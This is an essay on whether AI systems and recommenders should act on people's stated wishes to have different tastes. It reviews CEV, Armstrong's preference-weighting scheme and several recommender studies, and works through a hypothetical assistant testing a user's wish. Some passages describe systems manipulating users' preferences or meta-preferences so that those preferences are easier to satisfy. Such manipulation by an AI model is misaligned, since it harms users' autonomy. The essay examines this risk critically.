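A harder case involves Fred's wish to be a better person. Fred decides to murder Steve, claiming that Steve hurts people. An AI that can read his mind finds that his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Fred also hopes to become a celestial being who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger even after he stops believing in celestial beings, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

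In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI tests the wish by taking away a false belief and checking whether the wish survives. This would catch Dana's wish if it came from a mistaken idea of what exercise would do for her. It works less well for Tom, because he is right that wine costs four times as much as beer. If he knew more and thought faster, he would still wish he liked beer. On reflection he might explain that he only wants to save money, and the AI is supposed to ask whether a person wants a desire included in his volition before relying on it. But Yudkowsky doesn't have the AI ask what Tom would want if the prices were equal.

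Yudkowsky also suggests judging how far to trust an extrapolation by its spread, muddle and distance. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should stop and call a programmer.

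Extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can lead to a future self far from the present one. Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to be quick to accept a distant future self's warnings and slow to accept its instructions. Under this rule, the AI would have to meet a higher standard to change Dana's tastes than to leave them alone, which seems right even if her wish is real. But the essay describes what an AI should aim for, not how to build one. Yudkowsky writes only that the AI does "something complicated" to turn its knowledge of Fred's brain into his volition.

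### Real preferences and approved beliefs

*Stanovich on CEV*, a forum thread about Yudkowsky's proposal, raises the main difficulty. Its opening post quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich on John, who smokes but wishes he preferred not to. Stanovich suggests that John can form a third-order judgement by asking whether this wish matters more to him than his preference for smoking. If it does, he will feel more pressure to join a quitting programme or avoid smoky bars. If it doesn't, the wish may gradually fade.

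Stanovich doesn't assume that the highest level is the true self. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of a crew that has to repair a rotten boat at sea. They stand on some planks while they replace others, and the planks they stand on may be rotten too.

A commenter asks how to tell actual second-order preferences from improper beliefs about one's preferences. John might really want to lose his taste for cigarettes, or he might only believe it is good to think smoking is bad. One reply suggests asking whether smoking is actually bad and whether people with John's reflective preferences tend to do well. Another objects that "actually bad" and "do well" depend on values, so the suggestion is a start but isn't enough.

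The objection is correct, but the first reply also changes the subject. Smoking damages John's lungs whether or not he minds being a smoker, and people can repeat an approved opinion that happens to be true. His third-order judgement is unlikely to help either, because a man who has learned that he ought to disapprove of smoking will probably also say he is glad to disapprove of it. Stanovich's remark about smoky bars is more useful because it connects the wish to something John would do. A listener could check whether he avoids those bars when nobody is there to approve, although he might avoid them only to protect his lungs.

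### Armstrong's weights

Armstrong later set out a research agenda for combining one person's preferences into a single utility function. Since preferences can't be inferred from behaviour alone, he defines them by what happens in the person's mind. The basic unit is a partial preference, in which someone compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. The AI would ask short hypothetical questions that don't steer the answers, and estimate how strong each preference is. Armstrong acknowledges that this definition is a normative assumption.

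Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. The forum post *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the procedure as sorting the preferences by level, combining them from the top down, and updating the procedure after each level. But a higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower-level one. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

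*Resolving human values completely and adequately*, an earlier version of the scheme, describes how to score rewards. Each statement that a person might accept has a weight from 0 to 100 and an endorsement of a reward from −1 (fully opposed) to 1 (fully in favour). A reward's score is the sum of the statements' weights, each multiplied by its endorsement of that reward. Suppose "I like eating bacon" has a weight of 60, "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 50, and each fully endorses its own reward. Bacon then scores 60 and slimness 50. If the person also accepts "I'm not worried about my weight", with a weight of 30 and an endorsement of −1 for slimness, the score for slimness drops to 20. If that statement's weight were 80, the score would drop to 0 but no further, because not wanting to care about being slim is different from wanting to be fat.

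That distinction is useful for opposite wishes, such as "I wish I cared less about being in good shape", from the survey by Grubiak and colleagues. This wish would lead the system to give fitness less weight without giving it a reason to make anyone unfit.

The problem is that the weights measure how fully a person accepts a statement, whatever the reason. The system can consider evidence besides words, such as shame about a lack of discipline and steps the person takes to avoid bacon. But Tom completely accepts "I wish I liked beer." Suppose wine starts at 40 and beer at 30, and his wish has a weight of 50 and endorses beer at 0.5. Beer then rises to 55 (30 + 50 × 0.5), and the system will order him beer even at a wedding where the drinks are free.

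The agenda has two partial safeguards. First, a statement counts only as evidence of what is in the person's mind, so a polite remark about exercise would carry little weight if Dana privately didn't care. Second, the AI looks for the reason behind a wish. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI records that he wants happiness and respect, and steers him away from the relationship if it wouldn't bring them. Similarly, it could record that Tom wants to save money, not that he wants to like beer. But Armstrong describes this step for mistaken beliefs, and Tom isn't mistaken. Both safeguards also depend on knowing people's thoughts in far more detail than their words and behaviour usually provide.

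A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts, *A theory of human values*, worried that his scheme might lock in people's values too early because it uses each person's own meta-preferences to settle their final preferences. For example, if the system fixed Tom's preferences while wine was expensive, they would still favour beer after the price of wine fell.

### Would current proposals reject an uninformative wish?

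Franklin, Ashton, Armstrong and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call for a new field to study how AI systems change what people want. They think any ethical framework for preference change must include meta-preferences, such as some people's wish to lose their racist or sexist instincts.

Franklin and colleagues argue mainly against using idealised preferences, those a person would have with full information, time and calm, instead of meta-preferences. They point out that choosing calm reflection as the standard is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, as Sugden's Jane might. This shows that a system can't avoid meta-preferences by idealising. Franklin and colleagues also want systems to respect people's preferences about how their preferences change. Dana might be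 glad to start liking exercise because a friend took her running, but not because an app showed her subliminal messages.

They warn that people may misreport their preferences, that a question's wording can influence the answer, and that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. But they don't turn these warnings into a test for meta-preferences. The rule about strength would not flag Tom's case, because his wish for beer may be both strong and sincere.

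Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give any wish less authority. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is evidence of what someone values and should not be the target itself. In their view, an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. This would remove the most dangerous step, which is treating Dana's wish as a goal merely because she has it. A good AI assistant could instead ask what she hoped to get out of exercise, as a good personal trainer would. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't say how the assistant should interpret her answer, so the standards would still need a test for uninformative wishes.

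Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, come closest to providing one. They argue that preferences mix values with social pressure, addiction and passing fads. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. They don't think meta-preferences solve this, because deciding which ones to trust takes judgements from outside the preference framework. The equal-price test needs such judgements too, since a listener has to decide which disadvantages of a taste belong to its price. But they acknowledge that their own alternative also relies on outside judgements, so their criticism is a reason to state those judgements openly rather than to give up testing.

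The alternative is to build a definition of values into the method. Edelman and colleagues describe interviews, designed by Oliver Klingefjord and others, in which a language model asks people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant may first give a slogan such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The model then asks what the participant would pay attention to when wording the response, such as whether it was kind or supportive. Only criteria that are "not merely instrumental" count as values, so acquiring wealth would usually not qualify.

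This step could reject some uninformative wishes. If Tom said he wanted to like beer because it was cheaper, his reason would be instrumental and the wish would not count as a value. If Dana was only repeating something people say, she might have nothing to add when the interviewer asked what mattered to her about exercise. But the method depends on people knowing their reasons and reporting them. Dana could have absorbed her colleagues' approval so thoroughly that she sincerely described fitness as part of a good life. She might also accept a reason the interviewer suggested, a danger that Edelman and colleagues see in long conversations between people and AI systems. The interviews also ask how to act in a difficult situation, not whether a person should have different tastes, though a question about equal prices would fit into them easily.

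*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses "meta-preferences" to mean limits that designers place on how a system may change a person over time, rather than wishes stated by people such as Dana or Tom. The system tracks a person's preferences and beliefs as they change, and tries to improve the person's well-being within those limits.

One limit, called Epistemic Integrity, forbids the system from making people's factual errors worse and lets it help correct them. Correcting a false belief about the gym could remove a wish that depended on it. The limit doesn't help with Tom, who knows the correct prices, or with someone who says what others want to hear.

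Inner Coherence limits conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values. If the system treated Dana's remark as a real commitment, it would detect a conflict with her evenings on the sofa. It could reduce that conflict by making her keener on exercise or by making her care less about it, and the limit allows either. If she was only being polite, there was no conflict to begin with.

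Bounded Influence compares a person's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. It limits both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose the limit on the sum is 10, and the system makes Dana keener on exercise, creating a gap of 0.5 that is counted once a week. If the change lasts, the sum reaches the limit in 20 weeks, however much she wanted the change. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, such as a human tutor for a system that teaches. If Dana's baseline were a human trainer, the same change might hardly count. The method therefore slows all changes that go beyond the baseline, whether or not the wish behind them was informative.

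Reflective Endorsement requires that a person not look back with too much regret, judged by her preferences at the end of the period. This check comes too late for Tom, because if a system gradually turned him into a contented beer drinker, he might approve of the result, as Voorhoeve's Paul might once he was a banker.

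## Do recommenders serve people better by following their ideals?

Recommender systems are programs that choose which articles, films or posts to show someone, and researchers have used them to test recommendations based on real users' stated ideals. If Dana once said that she wished she liked exercise, a video app could show her running videos instead of the baking contests she usually watches. She might be grateful for them or scroll past them.

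Most commercial recommenders would show Dana the baking. Franklin and colleagues report that companies have largely stopped using people's own ratings, because ratings predicted behaviour less well than past behaviour did. But companies were mostly trying to predict clicks, purchases and time spent. A rating that poorly predicts what Dana will click on can still be a good guide to what she values.

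### Clicks, guesses and ideals

Suppose a film site is deciding what to offer Dana on Friday evening. It can look at what she has clicked on before, ask how many stars she expects to give a particular thriller, or ask what she would ideally watch. She might answer the last question by naming a documentary about the First World War.

Her clicks record first-order choices she made while tired, from whatever was on the screen. Her guess about the thriller is a forecast of a first-order liking, which the site can check against her later rating. Nothing that happens later will show whether her answer about the documentary was correct. It may express a meta-preference, but it may also mean that she would watch the documentary if she had more energy, or that it sounds like a good thing to say.

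### The article people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender to follow people's ideals and another to follow what they actually wanted. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. Participants rated how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. They also rated how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers used these answers to train models that predict new people's actual and ideal ratings.

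In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 of the posts. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of three recommendations from the remaining ten articles: the one that best fitted their predicted actual preferences, the one that best fitted their predicted ideals, or a random one. Both fitted recommendations did better than the random one on every measure. The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. The model that predicted ideals more often picked personal finance tips, while the model that predicted actual preferences more often picked a paternity scandal.

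| Outcome | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideals |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it (1 to 7) | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful (1 to 7) | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart (1 to 7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
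| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Likely to use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People enjoyed the ideal article less but felt better off for having read it. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept using the service, because the last row measures only an intention stated after a single article. The difference in that row is small, and both averages are below the midpoint of the scale. The payments were also hypothetical.

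The choice in the first row also differs from a click, because participants had to read something and were choosing between the recommended article and a random pick from the ten. In the ideal group, 60% preferred the random pick. Everyone then read the recommended article anyway, so that differences in who had chosen it would not distort the comparison of reactions. Among those who had turned it down, people given the ideal article still felt better off than people given the actual one. They also said they were more likely to read similar articles in future, by 0.27 points. The researchers had not predicted this result, and perhaps some participants found the article less dull than they expected.

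The comparison probably understated how many clicks and how much enjoyment a real platform would lose by following people's ideals. Among people in the training data for whom the two models disagreed, the article chosen by the model fitted to ideals scored about 15 points higher on the 100-point ideal scale, but only about 4 points lower on the actual scale. A company with years of someone's click data could probably find a much more tempting alternative, which would widen the second gap. The researchers had also chosen the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed so much, so the results may not apply to an ordinary mix of news.

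The ideal ratings may have expressed what people valued, or they may have been socially approved answers. The gains in the table would appear in either case. People who think they ought to care about personal finance can say so before reading the article and say afterwards that it did them good, and anyone can see that a company recommending savings advice looks more caring than one recommending a scandal. But participants readily admitted that they enjoyed the scandal more, so they weren't giving flattering answers to everything.

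In the training data, choosing an article for each person, instead of giving everyone the most popular one, raised actual ratings by 6.6 points but ideal ratings by only 3.2. A single article therefore came closer to matching everyone's ideal preferences than their actual ones. This could be because people were repeating a shared idea of what one should read, or because most people would benefit from the same financial advice.

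Even a sincere answer might not be a meta-preference. Khambatta and colleagues told participants to assume that every article took about two minutes to read, so the articles didn't differ in reading time. But finance tips can save readers money, and someone who wants those savings may be happy with their taste for scandal. The researchers could have tested this by asking participants whether they would still choose the finance article if they already knew everything in it, or whether they wished they found such articles more interesting.

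### Ranking Twitter by what users asked for

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, sharing or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

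Overall, people liked the tweets the algorithm chose slightly better than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18. Compared with the most recent tweets, the algorithm's selection contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17).

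Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, −1 if the reader did not, and 0 if the reader was indifferent, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

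When the researchers broke ties between tweets that a reader wanted equally by ranking the less hostile one higher, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not tilt further towards the reader's own side. But this rule adds the designers' judgement to the reader's request, and a reader who enjoys attacks on the other party might object.

The feed could not differ much from the two original feeds because it drew on the same tweets. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in their preprint that an average of 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both original feeds. The pool therefore held roughly 18 tweets, and any feed of ten had to include more than half of them. A platform could search millions of tweets and might find polite ones from the other side that users would welcome.

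Nobody used the simulated feed, so there is no evidence about whether it would have kept people on Twitter. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a feed of the most recent tweets. Milli and colleagues also cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that adding survey answers about individual posts to a ranking can improve user retention. This is encouraging, but those platforms used the answers as a small addition to engagement rather than replacing it.

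The question about tweets concerns what the feed should contain, so answering it is closer to choosing a menu than to stating a meta-preference. Like the diner who pays to have the burger removed, someone who can't resist political quarrels might ask not to see them, yet not wish to enjoy them less. But the answers don't look like mere politeness, because these users asked to see less from their political opponents, and people who wanted to seem open-minded would have asked for more.

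### Choosing a feed for somebody else

The participants in a smaller study valued balance much more. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, surveyed young American adults and then interviewed 20 of them about their ideal news feeds. In the survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, based on how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but had engaged with both about equally in the one-minute feed.

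The coins are a good idea because nobody can ask for more of everything. But Kim and colleagues counted a gap between ideals and behaviour whenever someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that kind of post one coin or none. An equal division would give each post 1.25 coins, so a person with no strong opinion could easily appear to be acting against an ideal. They also didn't interview four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to learn how people explain the gap, so the interviews can't show how common it is.

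In the interviews, each participant designed a feed for one of three imaginary people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They arranged posts from a set of 15, then compared the result with the same posts ranked by their original Facebook engagement. Most preferred the feed they had made, though neither was a feed they used themselves. The feeds participants made resembled the engagement ranking less than random orderings did.

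Balance and accuracy dominated the discussions. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy, nine mentioned informative content, seven mentioned relevance and only five mentioned entertainment. They had to trade these values against each other:

- One wanted some entertainment but said that facts and trustworthiness came first.
- Another allowed entertaining posts until people began throwing insults.
- A third hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to increase hostility between the parties.
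- A fourth disliked posts telling people they were wrong, but included some so that an undecided reader could see both sides.

Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would about how to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. Their ideal may have been sincere, but a recommender that learned from the posts they picked would still have failed to follow it.

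Kim and colleagues used imaginary readers to reduce the pressure to give approved answers, and they avoided labels such as "divisive" in the survey. This probably helped people speak freely, but using imaginary readers also changed the question from what participants want for themselves to what they want for others. A participant may think a young conservative should read fact-checks without wanting to read them herself, much as parents can wish their child preferred homework to television.

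The feeds people designed were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that following stated preferences need not trap people among views they share. But when Milli and colleagues asked people about tweets in their own feeds, choosing tweets based on their answers removed those from political opponents. People may ask for balance partly because it is socially approved, and do so more readily when the feed is for someone else. This is only a suggestion, because the studies also differ in their participants and posts, and many of the political tweets in Milli's study were hostile. A researcher could test it by having the same people design one feed for a stranger and another for themselves.

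### A guess that can be checked

Asking people what they will like can work very well. Between March 2023 and May 2024, MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a university laboratory, asked its members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, examined 551 of these guesses, made by 277 members who rated the films at least a day later.

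The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions. Chen and colleagues also trained several recommenders on up to 33 million ratings and combined all the machine forecasts with other information about the films and members. The combination reached 0.59, still below a member's single guess. Adding the guess to those signals reduced the squared error by 26%. Members' earlier guesses about other films could not replace the guess about the film in question.

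People's advantage over the trained recommenders was smaller in some tasks. When a member later rated two films differently, people's guesses had ordered them correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the recommenders, a difference that could be due to chance. The recommenders did at least as well as people on old films with many ratings. The 551 guesses cover only films that members went on to rate, and members tend to watch films they expect to enjoy.

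These results are a good reason to ask Dana how much she will like the thriller, since she may know that the trailer bored her or that a trusted friend loved it. But they are not evidence that she can report her ideals equally well. She could accurately guess that she will give a silly comedy four and a half stars and still wish she didn't enjoy silly comedies.

Even comparing people's guesses with their later ratings can miss an approved answer. A member who feels obliged to admire a famous classic may predict five stars and later award five stars, even if it bored her. But if people give approved answers only when they predict, and honest ones after watching, the later ratings will be lower than the guesses. On average, the ratings differed from the guesses by only 0.02 stars. No similar comparison is available for an answer about what someone would ideally want.

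### Can a system learn an ideal without asking?

The philosopher Étienne Brown argues that a recommender can't learn a person's ideals from behaviour. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes someone who skips one video in a social media feed and watches the next for twelve seconds. He might enjoy such videos and want more of them, or the video might have caught his eye although he considers it a waste of time. He might also have hated it, or stopped scrolling because his wife was talking to him. A recommender that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish these cases and will probably show him more of the same. Brown concludes that a system meant to help people act on their second-order desires could hardly avoid asking what they want.

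More data would rule out some of these explanations. If the man stops at cooking videos every day for a month, his wife's conversation is probably not the reason. But, as with the man who always drinks, his behaviour alone would not show whether he loves the videos or is ashamed of watching them.

Some kinds of behaviour seem closer to people's ideals than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, asked 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about basic values such as tradition and caring, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Scores run from −1, when the two rankings of values are opposite, to 1, when they match. Posts from the accounts people followed scored 0.30, but the algorithm's selection from those posts scored −0.15, meaning it tended to promote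 values people ranked low.

The researchers suspect that replies are part of the reason, since people often reply to posts that annoy them. Among Democrats, reposts scored 0.41, likes 0.25 and replies −0.07. Among Republicans, the scores were 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The details are uncertain because only 149 participants provided records of likes, reposts and replies, and a replication found a slightly positive match between the algorithm's selection and Republicans' values.

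Brown's argument is therefore too pessimistic about behaviour in general. Following an account or reposting a message gives some information about what a person claims to value. But reposting is public, and someone who wants to look kind may both repost kind messages and tell researchers that kindness matters. The behaviour that best matches people's stated values may match them because people have an audience in mind both when they act and when they describe their values.

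Asking doesn't remove the ambiguity either. If the man says he wishes he didn't enjoy such videos, he may be thinking of his lost sleep, or repeating what his wife says about them. The phone limits that Brown cites as evidence of the same conflict are just as ambiguous. One survey question Brown suggests is whether users would like to see more diverse content. Few people like to think of themselves as wanting less diverse content, so a platform would learn more by also asking whether they want more posts they agree with.

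Brown acknowledges two further difficulties. The first is that many users ignore the controls that platforms offer. MovieLens members left 98.8% of the prompts about unseen films unanswered, but that figure exaggerates their reluctance, because the site showed each member the prompt more than a hundred times on average, and about one member in seven gave at least one guess. The second is that a question can create the desire it asks about. Brown imagines a lawyer who realises she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Her new wish may be a good one, but the colleague's question helped create it.

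A recommender that followed only stated ideals could also keep people from discovering things about themselves. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian themes, which she would probably not have asked for. Brown hopes that recommenders can avoid this by telling users which groups they resemble and asking whether they want more of what those groups watch.

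### When is a change of taste welcome?

Recommenders can also change what people like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that a recommender trained to do well over a long period has the incentive Armstrong and Mindermann described, to make people's tastes easier to satisfy. They propose estimating how a recommender would change people's preferences and penalising changes outside a range they call safe. One way they define this range is by how people's preferences would have changed without the system's interference. They tested the method in simulations.

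Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that people welcome some of the changes recommenders cause. Suppose a film site gradually teaches two people to love silent films. One is delighted with the new taste, and the other misses the comedies she used to enjoy. The site has changed both by the same amount and in the same way, so a measure of cause and effect can't distinguish the welcome change from the unwelcome one. Ashton and Franklin conclude that the site has to know what each person thinks of her own preferences.

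This is right about telling the two viewers apart, but the title of their paper overstates the point. A site could prevent manipulation without knowing anyone's meta-preferences by never changing anyone's taste beyond a strict baseline, but this would also keep the first viewer from coming to love silent films. A site needs to know people's meta-preferences only if it is meant to allow the good changes while preventing the bad ones.

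Ashton and Franklin also distinguish what people think of a preference now from what they want to prefer in future. Someone may feel guilty about enjoying a film and have no plan to stop enjoying such films. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out on good food. His wish seems real, and he would probably still have it if mushrooms were free. But it is a wish to enjoy food more, and a recommender would be wrong to conclude that he thinks less of people who don't eat mushrooms.

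In practice, they propose that recommenders ask for consent. Before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, the recommender would warn the user and let them decide whether to see it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it inferred from a few evenings' viewing that someone loves 1970s musicals, that person could say whether they really like them or just happened to watch a few. This would catch many simple mistakes, but users might deny a taste that they are embarrassed to see written down.

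Ashton and Franklin admit that consent would not end manipulation, because a recommender could change the user's meta-preferences first. An app might show Dana months of posts admiring people who run before work, until she says she wishes she were like them, and then ask permission to make her keener on running. She would sincerely agree. What she said before joining the app might be a better guide than her consent, though she may also have changed her mind for reasons unrelated to the app.

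## Can an AI system run these tests before adopting a wish as a goal?

Maya watches short videos on her phone for about two hours most evenings. She tells her AI assistant, "I wish I wanted to watch fewer short videos." The assistant can read her calendar and change her phone settings, so it could change what she does by helping her stop earlier. If it adopted her wish as a goal, it would try to change what she likes, perhaps by filling her feed with duller clips until she lost interest. It should find out what she meant before doing that.

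Many people want to change how they use video apps, though not always by using them less. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users for *SwitchTube* (2023), and about half were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. About a third of the goals users described were to watch less, while about half were to watch different things, such as fewer comedy videos and more educational ones. The assistant should therefore start by asking Maya what she would rather be doing. Suppose she says that she used to love films and would like to enjoy them again.

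### Would she still have the wish if the videos cost her nothing?

Maya sleeps less because of the videos, and her partner complains about them. A film has drawbacks too, because she has to choose one and stay awake for it. For the equal-price test, the assistant asks whether she would still want to lose her taste for short videos if they didn't affect her sleep. It then asks separately about her partner's complaints and the effort of choosing a film. The two hours don't matter here, because a film takes as long as her videos do.

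The assistant needs Maya's own list of the downsides of watching. Her answers about imaginary evenings are guesses, but the assistant can check some of her answers against records. If she watches just as much on holiday, when she can sleep late, and says afterwards that she didn't mind, lost sleep probably explains much of the wish. But she may also be less tired or have better company on holiday.

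Attention is harder to classify. Kanwal and Tran warn that a recommender that serves short, fast clips may shorten people's attention spans and put them off longer material. If Maya can no longer follow a film, her lost attention could be an unwanted side effect of her taste or her reason for thinking the taste itself is bad. The assistant should ask her about attention separately, so that its own view doesn't decide the result.

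### Can she stop when she has a reason to?

The assistant can run the incentive test without paying or threatening Maya by looking at the nights before early flights and important meetings. If she puts the phone down at ten on those nights, she can stop when she has a strong enough reason. As with Caplan's drinkers, this doesn't show whether she is content to watch the videos or struggling to resist them.

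It would learn more by asking her at eight o'clock how long she plans to watch, then comparing her answer with how long she watches. Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, made a similar comparison for viewers of an American short-drama series, inferring their plans from what they paid for in advance. They watched 23 (82%) more episodes than they had planned and overspent by $5.51. In a later version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), Bao estimates that the temptation lasts about 11 minutes, while an episode lasts about one, so the viewer is still tempted when an episode ends and has to decide again.

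If Maya plans to watch for half an hour but watches for two hours, she may only want help with stopping. If she plans to watch for two hours and does, broken plans can't explain her wish. But Bao's viewers revealed their plans by spending money, whereas Maya only states hers and could say "half an hour" because it sounds reasonable.

If the assistant offered Maya a reward for watching less, the reward might weaken the habit the assistant was testing, as the payments to phone users did in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. After a paid week, she might have no reason to repeat the wish.

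### Would she rather lose the taste or the guilt?

Maya may also wish she could enjoy short videos without feeling guilty. For the opposite-wish test, the assistant can ask her about this on another day, then ask which of the two changes she would choose if she could wake up tomorrow with only one. The assistant needs to repeat the question on several days, with the options in both orders and in different words, because people can answer the same question very differently.

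Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found this problem in the kind of ratings companies use to train chatbots. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When people rated the harmfulness of two requests with the same meaning but different wording, their two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

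Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating and rewording some questions, then discounting answers that change too much. When they removed the least consistent raters from one dataset, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests. They leave open whether a chatbot trained on the remaining ratings would behave better.

A similar check would detect a wish that Maya made up on the spot. It would not detect the problem with Tom's wish for beer, because he would give the same answer however the question was worded, as long as wine stayed expensive. It could also miss the effect of Maya's lack of sleep, since she might choose to lose her taste for the videos every time if she were always short of sleep when asked.

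### What would she give up?

Accepting a free time limit is too easy to serve as the costly-choice test. The Hamilton Project reports that 89% of the people offered limits in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues used them without being paid to. If nearly everyone sets a limit, the assistant learns little when Maya sets one.

The assistant could offer to lock the video app after half an hour if she gives up $5 of credit, and then check a month later whether she still has the lock. To catch careless answers, it could also offer to lock her film app after half an hour for the same price. She has no reason to want that, so if she accepted both offers, neither choice would be good evidence.

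The month of records could also mislead the assistant. Lukoff and colleagues explain that people easily get around weak limits, but strict ones often frustrate them so much that they abandon the tool. For example, Maya might remove the lock because she couldn't open a video from a friend.

Even if she keeps the lock, that only suggests she wants to watch less. To test whether she wants a different taste, the assistant could suggest something that takes effort and might change what she enjoys, such as six film evenings with a friend. If she goes to all six, even when she has to turn down other plans, she probably does want to enjoy films, although she may just like the company.

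### How do the results combine?

The pass rates in this example are invented, since measuring real ones would require knowing in advance which wishes were substantive. Suppose that 40% of wishes like Maya's are substantive meta-preferences. The equal-price test passes 80% of those and 50% of the rest. Out of 100 wishes, it passes 32 of the 40 substantive ones and 30 of the other 60. If Maya's wish passes, the chance that it is substantive is

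32 / (32 + 30) ≈ 52%

Now suppose that the costly-choice test passes 70% of substantive wishes and 20% of the rest, and that within each group the two results are independent. Of the 32 substantive wishes that passed the equal-price test, about 22.4 also pass the costly-choice test, as do 6 of the other 30. The chance rises to

22.4 / (22.4 + 6) ≈ 79%

The other combinations follow in the same way:

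| Equal-price test | Costly-choice test | Chance that the wish is substantive |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | 79% |
| pass | fail | 29% |
| fail | pass | 48% |
| fail | fail | 9% |

A second test adds less information when the same wishes pass both tests for the same reason. By itself, the costly-choice test passes 28 of the 40 substantive wishes and 12 of the other 60, so a wish that passes has a 70% chance of being substantive. If every wish that passes it would also pass the equal-price test, the same 28 substantive wishes and 12 others pass both, and adding the equal-price test leaves the chance at 70%.

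This is likely to happen if Maya answers every question in one conversation and wants to make a good impression. The assistant would do better to combine her answers with evidence of what she did when she wasn't thinking about the assistant, such as what she watched on holiday.

How sure it needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If acting on a substantive wish brings a benefit b, and acting on any other wish does harm h, the assistant should act when the probability p satisfies

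p > h / (b + h)

Suppose that steering Maya's feed for months would bring her a benefit of 10 if her wish were substantive and a harm of 25 if it were not. The assistant would need a probability above about 71% that the wish is substantive, so it could act at 79% but not at 70%. A reminder at ten o'clock might bring a benefit of 4 and a harm of only 1. The threshold would then be 20%, so the assistant could offer the reminder without testing her.

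### Do answers to an AI interviewer predict what people choose?

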